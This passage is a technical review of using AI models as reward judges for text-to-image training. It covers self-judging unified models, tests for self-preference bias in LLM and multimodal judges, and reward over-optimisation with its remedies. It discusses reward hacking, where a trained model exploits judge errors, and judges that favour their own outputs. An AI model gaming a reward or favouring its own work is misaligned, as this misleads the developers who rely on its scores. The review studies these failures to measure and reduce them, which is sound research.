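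The paper highlights three benchmarks where the self-judged version beats the one judged by Qwen3-VL-30B, which it treats as the best outside judge. The lead is 1.2 points on GenEval, 2.1 on its harder successor GenEval2, and 2 on WISE, a test of world knowledge. On GenEval, however, the strongest outside judge is the Gemma model before instruction training, and the lead over that version is only 0.8. The lead on WISE appears only when BAGEL reasons before drawing, where the self-judged version scores 0.76 against 0.74. Without that step, it scores 0.52 against 0.53. The version judged by Qwen3-VL-30B also scores slightly higher on both forms of TIIF-Bench and on DPG-Bench at the lower of two image resolutions.

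GenEval has 553 prompts and normally uses four pictures per prompt. If the pictures are independent, a score near 89% has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and the difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The lead of 0.8 to 1.2 points could therefore be due to chance, even before allowing for variation between training runs. The 2.1-point lead on GenEval2 is more promising, but it narrows to 1.7 points at the higher resolution.

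The training algorithm affected the result more than the choice between BAGEL and a good outside judge did. With BAGEL as the judge, the GenEval score reached 85.3 under the FlowGRPO algorithm and 89.5 under Advantage Weighted Matching, which the table above uses. A team with a working outside judge might gain more from testing another algorithm than from changing the judge.

The comparison shows that BAGEL can supply a reward about as good as the best outside ones without help from a larger model. Total parameter counts overstate this achievement a little, because Qwen3-VL-30B uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token, while BAGEL uses about 7 billion. But Qwen3-VL-235B uses about 22 billion and still produced a weaker image model.

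### Testing the explanation

Huang and colleagues attribute BAGEL's success to what they call reward-policy alignment, where the policy is the model in training. BAGEL's two branches share a tokenizer, a vision encoder and pretraining data, so the understanding branch should be well suited to the kinds of pictures the other branch generates. According to this explanation, a judge with less general skill can give a better reward because it is better at judging these pictures.

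One of Huang and colleagues' tests supports a narrower claim. BAGEL's understanding branch can receive representations of a picture from two encoders, one made for understanding and one used in generation. The self-judged run scored 89.5 on GenEval with both encoders and 87.8 with only the understanding encoder, which equals the score of the run judged by Qwen3-VL-8B and is below that of the run judged by Qwen3-VL-30B. The lead on GenEval thus depends on information from the generator's encoder, which no outside judge had. Huang and colleagues chose the two-encoder setting after seeing these benchmark results, which gives the self-judged version a small advantage.

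BAGEL might also be good at this kind of judging in general. The reward needs a model that predicts captions well, and Huang and colleagues suggest that instruction training weakens this ability. The two Gemma3-12B models fit that idea, since the version without instruction training gave better results on two of the three measures and tied on the third. One could test whether relatedness matters by using BAGEL to judge pictures from an unrelated image model, such as Stable Diffusion 3.5. If it beat Qwen3-VL there too, its advantage would come from general skill at the task. If it lost, the shared-training explanation would be much stronger.

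A repeat with OmniGen2, another unified model, gives some further support. Its average over four benchmarks rose from 79.70 to 83.72 with Qwen3-VL-30B as the judge and to 84.85 with its own understanding branch, the much smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Long TIIF-Bench prompts account for about three-quarters of the 1.13-point difference between the judges, and the outside judge was slightly better on short TIIF-Bench prompts and DPG-Bench. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also exists as a separate vision-language model, so anyone could use it to judge another generator.

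The benchmarks don't seem to favour BAGEL, because its scores for its own images don't count towards the final results. An object detector scores GenEval, GPT-4.1 scores TIIF-Bench, and an older question-answering model scores DPG-Bench.

It is less clear whether the self-judge stays the same during training. Huang and colleagues define SpectraReward with a frozen judge, but their formula for the self-judged version gives the understanding branch the same weights, $\theta$, as the model in training. BAGEL has largely separate weights for understanding and drawing, so training could change only the drawing weights. If it does, the self-judge is as fixed as an outside judge, and the only difference is that it comes from the same model that draws the images.

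Yang and colleagues' explanation depends on a judge that improves along with the rewriter. Jin and colleagues state that their judge is frozen, so their results can't show whether updating it would help. Pan and colleagues' formula uses the current weights for the reward, and they report that training improved X-Omni's understanding of fine visual detail. Their judge may well have improved, but only a run with a frozen copy would show whether this helped the pictures.

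### Making the tasks but not the scores

A model can also create its own training tasks and leave the scoring to another model. *Mutually Adversarial Self-Training with Evolving Data for Unified Multimodal Models* (Zhou, Gan and Wang, 2026) does this with a method called MATE. The understanding branch writes four descriptions from a picture, and a filter removes those that don't fit the picture. The generation branch draws each remaining description eight times. The description with the lowest average score becomes the training task because the generator handles it worst. The branches also exchange roles, and generated pictures become difficult material for the understanding branch. The hardest outputs from one round become the starting material for the next.

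MATE is a self-training method, but the model being trained does not score its own outputs. All the main scores come from UnifiedReward, a separate frozen model. Another frozen model adds a small term for similarity to the original picture or text.

Zhou and colleagues tested it on Janus-Pro-1B. GenEval rose from 74.4 to 76.8, DPG-Bench from 82.1 to 83.8, and the average on nine understanding tests from 56.9 to 57.6. They report one training run for each result and advise caution about GenEval differences of less than a point. By that standard, most gaps between BAGEL's judges near the top of Huang and colleagues' table are too small to rank the judges.

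The outside reward seems to contribute more to the improvement than the difficult tasks do. The average score on the two image benchmarks rose from 78.3 before training to 80.3 with the full method. When Zhou and colleagues kept the starting material fixed and chose the easiest candidate instead of the hardest, the average still reached 79.5.

They also trained the same small model with SUDER, an earlier method in which each branch scores the other's output by how well that output predicts the original input. The model's GenEval score barely changed, from 74.4 to 74.3. This could mean that the understanding branch of a 1-billion-parameter model is too weak to be a useful judge. However, the paper says that it followed SUDER's published procedure but also that all methods shared the same scoring functions, so this run may not have used SUDER's own reward.

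### When each choice makes sense

The table below sets the main gains side by side.

| Work | Model in training | Judge | GenEval before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Separate rewriter | ImageReward and GPT-4V | 66 to 76 |
| Liu and colleagues | Z-Image | Qwen3-VL-32B | 75 to 82 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Janus-Pro-1B | UnifiedReward | 74.4 to 76.8 |
| Huang and colleagues | BAGEL | Qwen3-VL-30B | 84.0 to 88.3 |
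| Huang and colleagues | BAGEL | Itself | 84.0 to 89.5 |
| Jin and colleagues | BAGEL | Itself | 84.7 to 85.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | X-Omni | Itself | 68 to 81 |

The size of the gains doesn't show which judge works best, because the starting models and test settings differ. X-Omni, for example, had more room to improve than BAGEL. Even the same model's score before training can differ between papers, as with Z-Image, which scores 75% in Liu and colleagues' paper and 82% in Huang and colleagues'. Only the two rows from Huang and colleagues isolate the choice of judge.

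Self-judging is a sensible first choice for a unified model with a capable understanding branch, because it gives results close to those of the best outside judges and avoids running a second large model during training. A developer should first check the branch on pictures with known errors, including errors that the model itself often makes. If the branch misses these errors, a stronger outside judge is safer.

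The case for self-judging is weaker when the rewriter is separate from the image generator, as in Yang and colleagues' system. VILA has no special access to Stable Diffusion's encoder and was not trained with it, so Huang and colleagues' explanation gives no reason to expect VILA to judge the images better than an unrelated model would. Self-judging also saves less memory than it seems to, because Yang and colleagues' loop generates images, scores them and trains in separate stages. An outside judge could be loaded for scoring and removed before training starts.

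An outside judge for a rewriter can be fairly small. Liu and colleagues got somewhat weaker results with an 8-billion-parameter judge than with the 32-billion one, but the smaller judge still raised Z-Image's GenEval score from 75% to 77% and improved results on short TIIF-Bench prompts. It is the same size as the VILA model that Yang and colleagues trained. Using prompt probability requires access to the judge's probabilities for a supplied text, which open models provide. A hosted model that returns only written answers has to give scores instead, and its user should check that it doesn't give nearly every picture the same score.

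The choice also depends on the aim of training. Prompt probability suits users who need the right objects in the right places, but it is a poor measure of whether a picture is attractive. A rewriter that adds style and atmosphere needs a separate measure of appeal, from people or from a model trained on their choices. If the requirement is narrow and a program can check it, training on that check gives the strongest gain on that requirement. Huang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 directly on GenEval's checker and reached 92.8 on GenEval, against 85.7 with prompt probability. On long TIIF-Bench prompts, however, training on the checker scored 75.3, against 84.6 with prompt probability.

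The result should be evaluated by a different model from the one that supplies the reward. If the reward comes from an outside judge, the evaluator should come from another model family. If the model scores its own pictures, the evaluation should also check for self-preference, since the model's familiarity with its own pictures may lead it to overrate them.

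## Testing whether the judge favours its own work

A judge that gives its own output the top score may be right, because that output may really be the best. Self-preference is the tendency to rate one's own outputs above others of equal quality, so a test for it has to separate bias from quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, write the probability that a judge chooses its own answer over another model's as

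$$P(\text{own}\succ\text{other})=\sigma(\delta+b)$$

Here $\delta$ is the real difference in quality, $b$ is the bonus the judge gives its own answer, and $\sigma$ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the answers are equally good and the bonus is 0.4, the judge chooses its own 60% of the time. A fair judge whose answer is better by 0.4 does the same, so a win rate alone can't show self-preference.

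### Where it can enter the image loop

In Yang, Zhou and colleagues' method, Stable Diffusion draws the pictures and VILA scores them, so VILA never scores a picture it drew. *UniVBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models, uses this argument to set self-preference aside, since its generators and judges differ in design and training data. But the argument rules out only the most direct form of the bias, because VILA also writes the prompts, which shape the pictures, and rates its own written evaluations.

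During the training rounds, the model rates pairs of evaluations that it wrote itself. A fixed preference for its own text raises both ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which evaluation wins. A preference that varies with the wording can affect the result. For example, if the model favours phrasing that it finds likely, it can rate a typical evaluation above an unusual one with a more accurate score.

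The rewriter and the judge may also favour the same kinds of picture. If the same weights that add "fantasy" and "intricate" to prompts also favour fantasy pictures, the judge will overrate pictures from its own rewrites even when nothing shows who wrote the prompts. Checking its scores against an unrelated judge might not reveal this, because the second judge might have the same bias. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) compares pictures that a vision-language model picked from sets of 16 with pictures from an image model trained by reinforcement learning. Three vision-language judges, one from another family and one four times as large, accepted far more of the wrong pictures in the first group than in the second. All three therefore reported a smaller gap between the two methods than people saw.

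A unified model such as BAGEL can show self-preference in the literal sense, because it scores pictures it generated. During training, though, it compares its pictures only with one another, so a fixed bonus for its own work cancels out here too. The bonus would distort a comparison between BAGEL's pictures and another generator's.

### Comparing the judge with reference judgements

Chen, Wang and colleagues estimate the bias by subtracting the win rate that fair judges would give:

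$$\mathrm{DBG}=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(\delta+b)-\sigma(\delta)\big]$$

The combined verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, none of which is under test, approximates the verdict of the fair judges and is called the gold judgement. Each tested judge compares its own answer with a rival's in both orders, and the probabilities are averaged. The main experiment uses 500 instructions from AlpacaEval.

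One of their cases shows why the subtraction matters. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model from Alibaba, gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The gold judgement gave Qwen's answers 54.5%, so Qwen's DBG score is $52.3-54.5=-2.2$ points, which means it slightly underrated its own work. Llama gave Qwen's answers 50.0% on the same pairs, so comparing only the two models' judgements would suggest that Qwen favours itself.

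Small models had much higher DBG scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters scored 41.7 points and one with 14 billion scored 2.1. Part of that difference may come from random choices rather than favouritism. Suppose a weak model's answers win 8% of comparisons under the gold judgement. If that model judges at random, it picks its own answers 50% of the time and gets a DBG score of 42 points, even though it has no preference for its own work.

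The gold judgement can also be wrong. On 100 pairs of answers, human annotators agreed with it 74% of the time. The errors partly cancelled out in the totals, where the stronger model won 66% of comparisons by the gold judgement and 63% by the human one. But that difference is larger than many large models' DBG scores, so a score of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence of bias.

### Philautia-Eval

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) test multimodal models with a method called Philautia-Eval, from the Greek word for self-love. Each of 12 models wrote a one-sentence caption for each of 4,500 photographs. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, producing 1,296,000 scores.

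They average the scores for each pair of writer and judge, then standardise the averages in two steps. The first step subtracts each judge's mean and divides by its standard deviation, which removes differences in strictness. The second does the same for each writer across all its judges, which removes differences in caption quality to the extent that the judges agree on it. The result for a model judging itself is its philautia score. A positive score means the model rates its own captions more favourably than the average judge does.

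An invented example with three models shows the calculation.

| Captions by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Philautia score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Model B | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.22 |
| Model C | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.41 |

Model A gives itself the highest score in the table but has the lowest philautia score, because judge C also ranks A's captions first. Model C has the highest philautia score although it ranks its own captions second. Judges A and B both rank C's captions last, at −1.22 after the first step, while C gives them its average score, which is 0 after that step. These three values have a mean of −0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so C's score for itself becomes $(0+0.82)/0.58$, about 1.41.

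All 12 models in the real test had positive philautia scores, both with and without reference captions. If each score were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all 12 being positive in one setting would be 1 in 4,096. Without references, the scores ranged from 0.86 for Molmo-7B to 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B, with GPT-4o at 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1.84. The highest possible score with 12 judges is $\sqrt{11}$, about 3.32, so InternVL2.5-8B scored its own captions much higher than nearly all the other judges did.

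These scores measure how unusual a model's rating of its own work is, but not how many points the model adds. One extreme judge can also distort them. LLaVA-1.5 rated Qwen2.5-VL's captions so harshly that including it in the calculation lowered Qwen2.5-VL's philautia score with references from 0.93 to 0.49.

The method also can't show whether a judge favours its own text or has misread the image the same way twice. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a stack of wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't in the photograph. It then gave this caption a perfect score, while most of the other judges scored it below their averages.

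Some models also favoured related models. The four models built on Qwen language models gave each other 12 scores, of which 9 were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors, with standardised scores of 1.40 and 1.30. One successor reuses part of LLaVA-1.5 and some of its training data, and the other was trained partly on captions by a related LLaVA model. Such links don't explain every case, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2 also favoured each other. In the image loop, VILA-40B is therefore a poor outside check on the smaller related model that learned from its evaluations.

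### From captions to pictures

Philautia-Eval tested judges on captions, not generated images, so its results are most relevant to the step in which VILA rates its own written evaluations. They don't show that a unified model favours its own images, since the judge doesn't receive an image as text to which it assigned high probability.

*VIF-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for generating images from several reference pictures, comes closer to testing this. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each scored images from OpenAI's and Google's generators.

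| Image generator | Score from GPT-5 | Score from Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (OpenAI) | 7.49 | 7.60 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 7.55 | 7.65 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 7.21 | 7.06 |
| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | 7.13 | 6.80 |

The scores show no sign that either judge favours its own developer's images. On average, GPT-5 scored OpenAI's images 0.35 points higher than Google's, while Gemini scored them 0.70 points higher. If each judge favoured its own developer, GPT-5 would have given OpenAI the larger lead. But the test covers only four generators from the two companies, and a judge and generator that share a developer are less closely connected than ones that share weights.

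*EduIllustrate* (2026) reports the opposite result for illustrated teaching material. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview gave its own material 88.8%, while GPT-5 gave it 79.6%. GPT-5 gave its own material 81.8%, 20.6 points more than Gemini gave it. The paper concludes that both judges favour themselves and that Gemini does so less.

Scores from two judges can't support that ranking without an independent reference. Gemini put its own material 27.6 points ahead of GPT-5's, and GPT-5 put its own 2.2 points ahead. If Gemini's material really was 27.6 points better, GPT-5's bias would account for the whole disagreement. If the two sets were equally good, nearly all of it would come from Gemini's bias. The material also combined text with pictures, so the judges may have been responding to the writing.

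### Recognition or familiarity

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng proposed one explanation in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024): a judge recognises its own text. According to the summary of that work in *Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), models that recognised their outputs better also favoured them more, and fine-tuning strengthened both tendencies.

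Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri suggest a simpler cause in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), which is that judges favour familiar text. Familiarity is usually measured by perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Pan and colleagues used the same mean as a reward. A text has a perplexity of 2 if the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, and 4 if it gives each a probability of 0.25. A model tends to write text that it finds likely, so its own answers usually have low perplexity when it judges them, and it could favour them without recognising them as its own.

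Familiarity also explains why a judge might favour a related model with similar output. Chen, Wang and colleagues found some support for this when they had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one style. The DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the 70B version from 3.3 to 1.4. Training two different models on the same data also reduced the bias in both. But a judge may also recognise its own work by its style, so the drop after rewriting doesn't rule out recognition as the cause.

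*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models tend to judge an output more favourably when the conversation implies that they produced it.

### How much survives the controls

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks whose answers a program can check, including mathematics, factual questions and code. They looked at cases where either the judge's own answer or the other answer was correct, but not both. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on the MATH500 mathematics problems, it was right 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

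The first figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a strong model could score well by always voting for itself, without judging at all. If it were right in 95 of 100 such cases, 95% of those votes would be correct. The 86% figure is a better test of the judge because it covers only the cases where voting for itself is a mistake.

That figure has its own weakness. A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the solution, so it may choose wrongly no matter who wrote the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separate the two explanations by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

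$$\Delta=s_J(o_J,o_R)-s_J(o_K,o_R)$$

$s_J$ is the probability that judge $J$ chooses the first answer in the brackets. The judge compares its own answer, $o_J$, and a stand-in from another model, $o_K$, separately with a better answer, $o_R$. If it chooses the stand-in over $o_R$ as often as it chooses its own answer, the mistake of choosing the worse answer doesn't depend on having written it.

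| Judge and task | Chose its own inferior answer (%) | Excess over the stand-in (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, factual questions | 65.4 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AlpacaEval | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2 | −17.8 |

Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference remained after this control, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. The body of the paper attributes the other 89.6% to the judge's uncertainty, but the abstract can give the opposite impression because it says that the results still significant after the control cover 89.6% of the effect. GPT-4 chose its own weaker summaries less often than other models' weaker summaries, which is notable because Panickssery and colleagues based their case for self-preference on news summaries.

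Some effects remain large despite the average of a tenth. Qwen2.5-72B still had an excess of 20 points in mathematics, though that figure is based on only 20 examples. The control may also remove too much. If some stand-ins came from the judge's own model family, subtracting them would remove favour towards that family as well as the judge's uncertainty.

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares answers of similar quality instead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 questions, and the paper treats answers within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale as equal. Each model then compared its own answer with an equal one twice, with the order swapped the second time. The paper measures bias as the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times, minus the same share for pairs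 of other models' answers.

Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of 30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of −22.9 points. The definition of equal quality is rough, because the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the permitted gap. The paper's tables of results by type of task contradict each other, so only the overall figures are useful.

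Self-preference is therefore real in some models, but most reports from before these controls overstated it. The direction of the bias also varies, so we can't assume that VILA favours its own evaluations without testing it. A wrong label does the same damage to training whether it comes from favouritism or uncertainty, but the cause affects the choice of remedy, because replacing VILA with an equally uncertain outside judge would fix only the favouritism.

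### Remedies and what they cost

Koyama and colleagues combine several judges into a panel called Pomms. The version with the least bias has five members, including GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B. Its philautia score is 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o and 3.03 for InternVL2.5-8B when each judges alone. On Nebula, a set of captions rated by people, its correlation with human ratings is 56.4, slightly above GPT-4o's 56.1. On another set, Flickr8k-Expert, its correlation is 59.0, below GPT-4o's 61.5.

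A smaller panel of GPT-4o, InternVL and Eagle2-9B did better on both sets, at 56.6 and 62.7, with a philautia score of 0.45. It seems the better choice if agreement with people matters most. A panel of only GPT-4o and InternVL scored 1.31 for bias, worse than GPT-4o alone, so adding a judge doesn't always reduce bias. Koyama and colleagues fitted the panel's weights to about 26,000 human judgements. They didn't train a model against the panel, which could expose errors that its members share.

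Barzdukas and colleagues changed the judge's activations, the numbers a model computes as it reads. They found a direction in these numbers associated with self-preference and added it while Llama-3.1-8B compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. The best versions reversed 97% of the choices in which Llama had wrongly preferred its own summary.

The same versions also reversed 47% to 93% of the choices in which Llama had rightly preferred its own work. Making a judge less likely to choose its own work, regardless of quality, replaces one bias with another. Fine-tuning with DPO corrected fewer of the unjustified choices (49%) but reversed only 11% of the justified ones. Reminding the judge about self-preference in its instructions corrected none of the unjustified choices.

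Yang, Hu and colleagues instead have the judge choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority decides. This reduced the bias of four strongly biased models by 31.5% on average. LongCat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the average reduction for the other three was less than 20%. The change would be easy to try in the image loop, because VILA's template for rating evaluations already lists five criteria. Five separate choices could replace the single score it uses now.

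Evidence is mixed on whether having the judge reason before its verdict reduces self-preference. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, with self-preference increasing in Qwen models, and Yang, Hu and colleagues found that it sometimes raised the bias slightly.

### A test protocol for the image loop

The main test should measure whether VILA overrates pictures made from its own rewrites. It needs scores from the trained judge, the warm-up judge, an outside judge from another model family, and people.

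1. Take 1,000 prompts that played no part in training. Have the trained rewriter, BeautifulPrompt and ChatGPT rewrite each one, and draw the pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from the same starting noise.
2. Show people the user's original prompt with the pictures from the trained rewriter and ChatGPT, and ask which picture they prefer. Do the same for BeautifulPrompt and ChatGPT. Ask separately about visible defects, because *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that a vision-language judge followed human ratings well on fit to the prompt but was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text.
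3. Have each judge compare the same pairs in both orders. In *When the Judge Acts* (2026), agreement across orders separated a small image judge's good decisions from its bad ones, while agreement with a weaker judge that had the same position bias did not.
4. Subtract the rewriter's win rate among people from its win rate with each judge.
5. Repeat the calculation with BeautifulPrompt as the stand-in, using prompts on which people gave its picture and the trained rewriter's picture the same verdict against ChatGPT's.

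Suppose pictures from the trained rewriter beat ChatGPT's 55% of the time among people and produce the following results with the judges.

| Judge | Win rate of the trained rewriter (%) | Excess over people (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Outside judge | 58 | 3 |
| Warm-up VILA | 62 | 7 |
| Trained VILA | 66 | 11 |

The outside judge shares some of the preference, and the self-rewarding rounds added 4 points to VILA's excess. If trained VILA and people disagree on 30% of the prompts, 1,000 prompts are enough to detect the 11-point excess, because its standard error is about 1.7 points. The stand-in shows whether the excess is specific to VILA's own rewrites. If trained VILA overrates BeautifulPrompt's pictures by 9 points on the matched prompts, most of the excess comes from a general preference for ornate pictures. Using another judge with the same preference would not remove that part of the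 excess.

A second test should cover the written evaluations. VILA and an unrelated model each evaluate the same few hundred picture pairs, and people decide which model's evaluation of each pair is more accurate. VILA then makes the same judgement, with the two evaluations shown in both orders. Its DBG score is the rate at which it picks its own evaluations minus the rate at which people pick them. Repeating the test with VILA's evaluations replaced by equally good ones from a third model shows how much of that score comes from uncertainty.

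The evaluation test should also include a run without the pictures. *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment* (2025) describes a model that scored its own descriptions of images, both with and without the images. The two sets of scores had a moderate positive correlation, so the wording alone partly determined the result. If VILA chooses the same evaluations without the pictures, it is judging the writing and can't tell which evaluation describes the pictures correctly, so its choices should not be used as training pairs.

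## How training exploits an image judge

A judge can agree well with people on a fixed set of pictures and still be a poor guide for training. Training favours whatever scores highest, and a picture can score highest because it is good or because the judge overrates it. The judge's errors on the highest-scoring pictures are therefore overestimates on average, even if its errors average zero over ordinary pictures. When these errors raise the reward while true quality stays flat or falls, the result is reward hacking.

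### The error in the best of eight

Suppose a picture's score is its true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest score among eight pictures is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, which is $1.42\times1.41$, or about 2.0 points. Quality and error contribute equally to the variance, so each accounts for half of this lead on average, and the top-scoring picture's quality is only 1.0 point above the mean. A judge that made no errors would pick a picture whose quality is on average 1.42 points above the mean.

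Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind. With an average error of zero, it reads

$$\mathbb{E}[q\mid s]=\bar q+(s-\bar s)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

where the bars mark averages. If the error had three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter of the winner's lead would be real.

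Yang and colleagues average three readings of each picture. This reduces the random error, which changes from one reading to the next, but not the bias that recurs in every reading, such as an extra point for glowing light. If the random error and the bias each have a variance of 0.5, the winner's lead breaks down as follows.

| Readings averaged | Lead in score | From quality | From bias | From random error |
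|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.01 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.84 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Unlimited | 1.74 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0 |

Averaging scores leads to a better choice, but it also makes the winner slightly more biased, because random errors decide fewer of the comparisons. These errors do limited harm even without averaging, because over thousands of preference pairs they favour plain and ornate pictures equally often and mostly cancel. But bias favours the same kind of picture every time, so the rewriter can learn the words that produce such pictures.

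In this simple model, harder selection always improves the picture a little. Quality falls only if the features that the judge overrates start to damage the picture, or if the judge's errors grow on pictures unlike those it learned from. Suppose each style term in a prompt adds 0.5 points to the score. The first three terms each raise quality by 0.3 points, and each later term lowers it by 0.2. Three terms raise the score by 1.5 and quality by 0.9. Eight terms raise the score by 4.0 but leave quality 0.1 points lower than with none.

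### Over-optimisation in text

Gao and colleagues measured this rise and fall in language models. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the large model's score. One way to optimise is to sample $n$ answers and keep the one with the highest score. With this method, the large model's score followed

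$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where KL is the divergence from the starting model, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors take over. The score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and is back where it started at twice that distance. They chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then held for up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning, the formula was $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$, which also rises and then falls.

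Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. A KL penalty acted like stopping training early, and it did not measurably improve true quality at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their settings. If it holds for images, the penalty in Yang and colleagues' objective only slows reward hacking.

DPO also over-optimises, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length didn't remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

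More human comparisons help, but slowly. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the best achievable performance grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting model. When $\log M$ is the smaller of the two, increasing $K$ brings no benefit, and going from 1,000 comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%.

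### Janus-Pro under four reward settings

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in pictures. They trained the unified model Janus-Pro in four settings, each with a different reward. The first used HPS, which predicts human preference. The second used GDino, which checks for the requested objects with an object detector. The third used ORM, a multimodal model fine-tuned to decide whether a picture matches its prompt. The fourth combined HPS and GDino.

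Each reward improved the measures most similar to it. With GDino or ORM as the reward, scores for human preference and visual appeal fell. With HPS, those scores rose but the measures of correct objects and relations fell, and the metrics collapsed shortly after step 1,200. PickScore and two broader measures did not rise consistently under any reward. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate gains.

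The pictures changed in ways that fit the rewards. Training with HPS, alone or combined with GDino, produced vivid, over-saturated colours. Training with GDino or ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, where those objects are easy to detect. All four settings produced distorted structures, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures to find out why no reward prevented the distortions. The pictures in each pair had the same prompt, and people had marked one as free of artifacts (visible generation errors) and the other as flawed. A reward that gives both pictures the same score counts as half right.

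| Reward model | Right | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA, an image-quality scorer | 80 | 0 | 122 | 0.39 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 0.42 |
| DeQA, an image-quality scorer | 104 | 0 | 98 | 0.51 |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 0.53 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 0.56 |
| GDino | 46 | 143 | 13 | 0.58 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 0.68 |
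| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 0.80 |

Guessing would score 0.50, with a standard error of about 0.035, so HPS and DeQA can't be distinguished from guessing. GDino and ORM fail mainly by giving both pictures the same score. When GDino's scores differ, it is right 78% of the time. The aesthetic score did worse than guessing, rating the flawed picture higher in 58% of pairs. Yang and colleagues' clearest gains were on an aesthetic score, so those gains could have come with more distorted pictures.

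### ArtifactReward

Hong and colleagues' remedy, ArtifactReward, uses an existing vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to check whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts. The reward is the probability that the model answers "no" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". If "no" has a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75.

Hong and colleagues improved the question without training the model. A program tested the current wording on about 200 labelled examples and collected the pictures that were misclassified. A language model then suggested what was wrong with the wording and wrote new versions, and the program kept the versions that best predicted the labels. The first version was a single short question. One of the final versions lists irregular lighting, misplaced objects and blending errors, and tells the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles.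 If Hong and colleagues tuned the wording on the same pairs that they used for testing, the accuracy of 0.80 is too high.

They then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the results on the world-knowledge benchmark WISE. GPT-4o scores the pictures, weighting consistency with the prompt at 0.7, realism at 0.2 and looks at 0.1.

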